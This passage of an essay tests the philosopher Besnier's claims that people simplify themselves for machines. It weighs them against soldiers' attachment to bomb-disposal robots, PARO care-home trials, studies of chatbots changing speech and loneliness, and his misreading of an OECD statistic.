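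The contradiction was clearest in 2024. A pocket edition of Besnier's book with Alexandre reissued the prologue that year. In May, Besnier, Besse and Duquesne published *Intelligence artificielle*, an opinion piece in the newspaper *La Croix* that criticised society for believing that technology is neutral.

The historian Melvin Kranzberg said that technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral, which removes part of the difficulty. *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026), a three-way discussion of how AI changes people and societies, starts from this idea. Besnier could accept it too, but he would have to give up the claim that everything depends on use.

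Besnier should be careful about using the word "wants" for machines, since he is hard on engineers who see minds in them. The philosopher Gilbert Simondon was already criticising mythical pictures of technology in the 1960s (La Vie des idées, 2025). Simondon pointed out that an educated person would never credit a figure in a painting with a will of its own, yet will talk about machines that threaten humanity as if they had one.

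His interviews suggest a better version of the argument, in which the ambition belongs to companies. He told DirectIndustry e-magazine that large industrial groups impose "the needs of machines" on everyone else. In MedicalExpo e-magazine he said that we are the playthings of institutions that innovate first and only then wonder what to do with the result. He also granted to Labroux-Satabin that AI could serve human culture if people could treat it as a mere tool. Together, these remarks suggest that a machine stops being a tool when institutions leave people no choice but to use it. This fits both the telephone menu and functional stupidity well.

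It also fits his remedy, which is to consult citizens, scientists and experts before research begins. But then he has to drop the claim that innovation would continue against everybody's wishes, because consulting people would be pointless if that were true. The claim is doubtful anyway. SoftBank, for example, stopped making its companion robot Pepper in 2020 because too few people wanted one.

### Nao, ChatGPT and his later view

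Since 2020 Besnier has kept the idea of simplification but changed parts of it. He told MedicalExpo e-magazine about videos in which a withdrawn old woman sits among her relatives, and her face lights up when the robot Nao comes in singing old songs. He calls this "pathetic because it is not false". Nao can sing the same nursery rhyme fifty times a day, which no grandson would have the patience to do. The relatives may decide that they needn't visit every week. Besnier says the woman has Nao because she is lonely, but that having it makes her lonelier.

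This is a better argument than the one about the dog, because it only requires the robot to please the old woman. Her relatives are the ones who adapt, so the robot doesn't have to change how she speaks. The interviewer objected that some old people have no visitors to lose. Besnier replied that the loneliness sustains itself, which doesn't answer the objection.

In the same interview, Besnier described doctors who adapt too. He works with lung specialists who treat sleep apnoea with machines, and says they are almost happy that they no longer have to see patients or draw out the problem by talking. He admits that some of this is just relief at a lighter workload. But the doctors are also giving up conversation because a machine has made it unnecessary for the task, which is close to what he feared in *L'Homme simplifié*.

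Chatbots were a harder case for Besnier. At the 2023 lecture, his host, the philosopher André Comte-Sponville, said he had asked ChatGPT for a magazine article and a love poem to his wife. He found the article flat but not stupid, and the poem no masterpiece but not absurd. Besnier agreed that ChatGPT might be the way to test his distinction between signs and signals. He said that a red light is a signal because drivers stop at it without negotiating, and that ChatGPT's words are also signals because each one triggers the next by statistical probability.

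But Besnier has shifted from the person to the machine. A red light is a signal because of what the driver does, whereas ChatGPT's words are signals because of what happens inside the machine. The star-key syndrome was always about the person using the machine, and that person doesn't seem to have become any simpler here, since Comte-Sponville was interpreting signs when he read the poem and formed an opinion of it.

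Chatbots remove much of the syndrome. The woman could now tell one about her father, with all her hesitations, and get a sensible answer. She doesn't have to learn the machine's language because it can handle hers. Besnier's argument about Newspeak depended on a limitation that machines no longer have. She still has no choice, though, if the chatbot is the only way to reach the company.

The piece in *La Croix* doesn't deal with this. Besnier and colleagues repeat that the first danger is that people will become machines by interacting with them, and that people impoverish their language when they communicate through digital interfaces. They also argue that algorithms pick out the strongest statistical relations in their data and neglect the others, so people who rely on them become more alike. Chatbots increase this threat, since people are more likely to pick up phrases from a machine that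 talks well than from a telephone menu. The evidence they give, however, is about navigation. They say that London taxi drivers who use maps have a more developed hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, than those who use GPS. If so, a machine can weaken a skill that people hand over to it, but finding a route is a very different skill from using irony.

Besnier has become less sure that people will keep accepting that they must adapt to machines. In 2019 he expected the saying "the more I know men, the more I love machines" to apply to more and more of life. When someone at the 2023 lecture asked him whether the young were condemned to depression, he said he wasn't convinced that the world of machines could fascinate people for long. He saw young people who felt cheated by the big technology companies and wanted to use the same tools for shared workshops and canteens.

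## What trials, field studies and surveys show about his claims

Besnier argues from novels, anecdotes and imagined cases, and offers no data. The researchers who have studied soldiers, care-home residents and chatbot users were not testing his claims, so their results are only indirect evidence about them. Three of his claims are specific enough to compare with those results: that people grow attached to machines they know to be machines, that companion robots may replace human care, and that regular use changes how people speak and get on with one another.

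### Soldiers and their robots

In his chapter for Parizeau and Kash, Besnier mentions bomb-disposal soldiers in Iraq who confessed that they had come to feel sympathy for their robots. He gives no source for the story. He takes it as support for the idea that modern people never quite gave up animism, the belief that things have souls.

In *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal specialists about the robots they used every day. The robots were remote-controlled, looked nothing like a person or an animal, and were not designed to be sociable. All 23 specialists defined a robot as a tool or a machine, but many had named theirs. One team called its robot Danielle so that the youngest man would have "a woman to cuddle with" when they slept in the truck. Another soldier coaxed his robot, Elly, with "C'mon honey" while he used it to take bombs apart. A Navy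 team leader whose robot blew up remembered being angry at the loss of equipment, glad that it wasn't him, and a little melancholy about the "poor little fella."

People grow fond of machines they know to be machines, at least in a job where the machine may save their lives. But this doesn't look much like animism, because the soldiers were mostly joking and knew it. After one man lost a robot, a sign appeared at the base with his name and the words "Why did you kill me?" Carpenter points out that people also name cars, tanks and rifles. When she asked one soldier about his feelings for robots, he said the most common were anger and frustration, because the robots kept losing radio contact or spinning in circles.

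The interviews are harder to reconcile with Besnier's distinction between tools and companions. He welcomes robots that do dangerous practical work, and one sergeant called his "an extension of my hands", which is close to Besnier's own definition of a tool. Yet users gave these robots names and felt affection and mock grief for them, though nobody thought they could replace a colleague. One soldier described "a sense of loss" but immediately added that it was nowhere near as bad as seeing a friend wounded. So attachment alone doesn't show that a machine has started to take a person's place.

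Carpenter recruited a small group of soldiers through social networks and military contacts, so she can't say how common their experiences are. She also had to rely on what they told her, and they said that fondness for a robot never affected their decision to send it into danger. Carpenter worries that it will, according to Armstrong's University of Washington article about the study, *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, but her interviews don't show that it does. Soldiers may not want to admit that they hesitated over a machine, and only someone watching them at work could find out whether they did.

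Spatola (2019), in *L’interaction Homme-Robot, de l’anthropomorphisme à l’humanisation*, reviews psychological research on anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human characteristics to things that aren't human. On this account, the habit is largely automatic. People faced with something unfamiliar use the knowledge that comes to mind most easily, which is about their own species, and correct it as they gain experience. A soldier can therefore know what a robot is and still call it "she". Spatola adds that researchers have so far done relatively little work on how people perceive robots. Seeing a machine in human terms is also only a first step towards caring about it.

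Roboticists told Besnier that they build humanoids because a human shape suits human surroundings. Spatola also disputes this, arguing that a robot without a human shape could be perfectly adapted to a house, since it could balance better on more than two legs and doesn't need a mouth to talk. Human features do seem to help people accept the machine, however.

### PARO against a switched-off PARO

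Besnier's second claim is that companion robots may replace human care. Clinical trials can show whether the robots do enough good to be a plausible substitute, but they can't test the part of his claim that is a prediction about institutions.

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, compared PARO with an unusually good control, the same seal with its robotics disabled. They enrolled 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes and randomised whole homes to one of three groups. Residents in nine homes got PARO for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week, for ten weeks. Ten homes got the disabled seal on the same schedule, and the other nine continued with usual care. A research assistant followed a short script when giving a resident the seal, then left them to do as they liked with it.

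Residents looked at the working PARO more than at the disabled one, by 0.61 standard deviations (a medium difference), and talked more, by 0.29 (a small one). Mood and agitation did not differ significantly between the two seals. Compared with usual care, residents with PARO showed more pleasure, by 0.20 standard deviations, and less agitation as scored from video, by 0.12. But when care staff rated residents' agitation over the previous fortnight, the three groups were about the same.

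A robot that moves and cries evidently interests people more than one that doesn't, but the limited comfort it gives may come from having something soft to hold. That would weaken the case for artificial empathy, and Besnier could welcome it, because a plush toy doesn't threaten to make people superfluous. However, the trial had no group that got 45 minutes a week of a person's company instead, which is the comparison that would matter most to him.

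Later reviews haven't strengthened the case for the robots much. A review of reviews from December 2025, *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, includes a pooled analysis by Ong and colleagues with 1,256 participants, which found improvements in agitation, positive mood and social interaction, but none in depression, quality of life or cognition. The result for social interaction only just reached statistical significance. It was also based on observers' scores for facial, physical and verbal engagement, and a resident can score well on those by talking to the robot seal.

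Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, collected 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants, including children as well as old people, in 17 countries. They could pool 20 of the trials, and used a stricter method of calculating uncertainty than they had at first. Of seven outcomes, including agitation and depression, only neuropsychiatric symptoms (a broad category that includes delusions and apathy) improved significantly. That result came from six trials, and leaving out any one of five of them made it non-significant. For all seven outcomes, the range of effects to expect in a new setting included no benefit. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support routine use, and that robots should "augment, rather than substitute for" care by people.

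People can react quite differently to different robots even when the average effect is weak. In *Social robots in advanced dementia*, a trial published in 2015, 101 nursing-home patients had therapy sessions twice a week for three months with the humanoid robot Nao, with PARO or with neither. Apathy decreased in both robot groups, but the Nao group's scores fell on one of two cognitive tests. Because the robots were used in therapy sessions, these results reflect the combined effect of robot and therapist.

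### Less human contact, or more?

Besnier feared that relatives would visit the old woman less once the singing Nao kept her happy. None of these trials reports a count of visits, and none of the seven outcomes in Kim and Jeon's review measures how much time staff or family spend with a patient. Moyle and colleagues came closest by recording how much residents used the PARO seal to engage socially. The working PARO did not do significantly better than the disabled one on this measure.

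*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) tested the arrangement closest to what Besnier fears. In six Japanese group homes for people with dementia, staff put PARO on the table in the day room, announced "PARO is here", and then intervened as little as they could. Some homes did this for an hour once a week and others three times a week, for a month. Among the 85 residents in the final analysis, symptoms improved somewhat more with three sessions a week, but the difference wasn't significant. The burden carers reported fell significantly in the three-session homes compared with the once-a-week homes.

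There are several reasons not to rely on that result. The pandemic stopped the trial well short of the 147 participants the researchers wanted. The trial had no comparison group without the robot. The carers who rated their own burden knew how often PARO was used, because they put it on the table themselves. PARO's developer co-wrote the paper, although he took no part in collecting or analysing the data.

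Even if the result is right, it could support either side. Inoue and colleagues speculate that less burdened carers have more patience and energy for residents. A manager could conclude from the same figures that the day room needs one fewer carer. The researchers didn't measure what the carers did with the relief, but they cite earlier work in which robots were more effective when carers joined in.

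In a master's thesis in medical ethics, *Les réticences des professionnels de santé devant l'utilisation des robots-sociaux*, Emmanuel (2019) looked for reluctance among geriatric staff in France and found less than the title suggests. She was part of a wider project, ROSIE, which sent a questionnaire to about a hundred institutions that had tried social robots and received 84 replies, 44 of them usable. For her own analysis, she used transcripts of four interviews with carers, two of them with pairs of staff, and added nine interviews with researchers and doctors.

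Few of the staff openly objected to PARO except on practical grounds. Only two carers thought it important to examine the questions of replacement and dehumanisation. Asked whether PARO had changed how the home worked, one said it hadn't changed much. Staff also said that no patient had ever asked for it. PARO seemed unlikely to replace carers in one home, where it was kept locked in an office in case somebody stole it and carers had to telephone if they wanted to use it.

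The carers' use of the PARO seal is the most useful detail for Besnier's question. One carer would show it to a resident and ask what it made them think of, and after that the conversation "starts all by itself". Others waited to hear what a resident took the seal for, and went along with that. PARO doesn't have to understand anything, because the carer and resident make up a meaning for it together. Their exchange is symbolic in Besnier's sense, and the robot prompts it.

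These carers worked in places that had chosen to try robots, and an institution whose staff strongly disliked the idea would probably not have bought one. Four interviews can show that a robot sometimes prompts human contact, but not that it usually does. Testing Besnier's prediction would require following homes with and without robots for a year or more and counting visits, staff hours and conversations.

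### Speech, habits and loneliness

Besnier's third claim was the hardest to test while social robots were rare and talked badly. It is easier to test now that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots. But unlike a social robot, a chatbot has no body that people can stroke, and its users carry it with them on their phones.

Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development looked for ChatGPT's effects on speech in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024). They transcribed about 280,000 academic talks and presentations from YouTube and tracked how often speakers used words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous". After ChatGPT's release, speakers began to use these words more than the earlier trend would predict. Some lecturers may have been reading out text that ChatGPT helped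 to write, but a later version of the study added several hundred thousand podcast episodes, where people are less likely to read from a script, and found a rise there too.

This is the best evidence so far that a machine can change how people talk to one another, and not only how they talk to the machine. In 2019 Besnier predicted something like Newspeak, with fewer words and no ambiguity. The finding doesn't match that, because "delve" is a fancier word than "look". It better fits his later worry that people who rely on the same algorithms become more alike. But a few fashionable words are a small change, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone had become worse at irony or argument.

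Carpenter's soldiers are also evidence against Besnier's claim about simplification. The man who said "C'mon honey" to Elly was steering the robot by remote control, so he was adding language to a task that didn't need any.

The main experiment on relationships is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. For four weeks, 981 adults used ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. People who used it more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialized less with other people. Those who used either voice at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, but the difference shrank among heavy users.

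Besnier's account of Nao, in which lonely people turn to a machine and become lonelier, would explain this pattern, but so would lonely people simply using chatbots more. The researchers assigned the kind of chatbot but let people choose how long to use it beyond a daily minimum, and they had no comparison group without a chatbot. They therefore can't conclude that heavy use caused the loneliness.

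The roboticist Catherine Pelachaud thinks such a bond can cause harm. She told Ben Ytzhak (2025), in *Does AI care about us?*, that people talk more freely to AI systems because they don't feel judged, and that this closeness can lead to dependency or withdrawal. This is an informed opinion, and she gave no figures for how often either happens.

How far these results apply to robots depends on the robot. The vocabulary result probably applies to any companion that runs on a language model and talks for hours a day, but it can't apply to PARO, which only makes seal noises. The loneliness result may be a fairly good guide for someone living alone with a talking robot, and the robot's body could make the attachment stronger. It is a poorer guide to care homes, where staff decide when the robot comes out and other people are usually in the room.

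### The 13 per cent and the brain

In the 2019 chapter, Besnier writes that an OECD report of October 2017 "establishes" that humans would do only 13 per cent of work activities better than robots. The report is almost certainly Stuart Elliott's *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*, which makes a much narrower claim.

Elliott asked a group of computer scientists whether the technology of the time could answer questions from the OECD's test of adult literacy, numeracy and problem solving. He then compared their answers with how well workers do on the test and how often they use those skills. The 13 per cent are the workers who use the skills every day at a level clearly above the computers'. Besnier misread this share of workers as a share of activities. The figure covers only three skills, all testable on paper or a screen, and it isn't about robots. A nursing assistant who seldom reads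 long documents at work falls outside the 13 per cent, even if no machine can wash a patient or calm one down. The figure has since become out of date, because language models now read and calculate far better than the software Elliott's experts had in mind.

Besnier also said, in his interview with Labroux-Satabin, that interacting with a machine activates the brain areas for automatic actions, but he named no study. Actions become automatic mainly through practice, and someone using an unfamiliar machine has to concentrate. As people repeat a sequence, control of it shifts towards circuits deep in the brain that handle habits. This happens whether or not a machine is involved, with tying shoelaces as much as with using telephone menus.

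Besnier could instead have cited a 2008 study in which Sören Krach and colleagues scanned people's brains while they played a simple game of cooperation and betrayal against a computer, two kinds of robot and a human. The brain regions that people use to think about other minds were more active when the opponent was more humanlike. People may well do less of this thinking with machines, which is close to what Besnier suspects. It doesn't follow that they act like automata, or that the habit spreads to their dealings with people. He also offers no evidence for his speculation about brain plasticity.

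### Where the evidence agrees and where it clashes

In both the interviews and the trials, robots held people's attention with very little technology. Bomb-disposal robots have no social features, and PARO's few were enough to keep residents looking at it. The soldiers, most of the French carers and the reviewers of the trials all treat the robot as a supplement to people.

Carers' accounts and trial results differ on how much good PARO does. Some of Emmanuel's carers described it as effective, even as an alternative to medication, while Moyle and colleagues found little difference between PARO and a toy in their effects on mood or agitation. Both could be right, because a carer may remember the afternoon when a silent woman began to talk, while a trial averages her response with those of everyone who ignored the robot. Emmanuel's carers also chose when to use PARO and stayed to talk, whereas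 Moyle's research assistants deliberately left.

The evidence on loneliness conflicts more sharply. Inoue and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which residents with PARO became less lonely than those without it, while in the MIT and OpenAI experiment the heaviest chatbot users were the loneliest. The machines and the people differ, but so do the circumstances. Somebody brings PARO into a room and takes it away again, whereas a person alone can use a chatbot all night. If that explains the conflicting results, Besnier should worry less about whether a machine shows empathy and more about who else is there when people use it.
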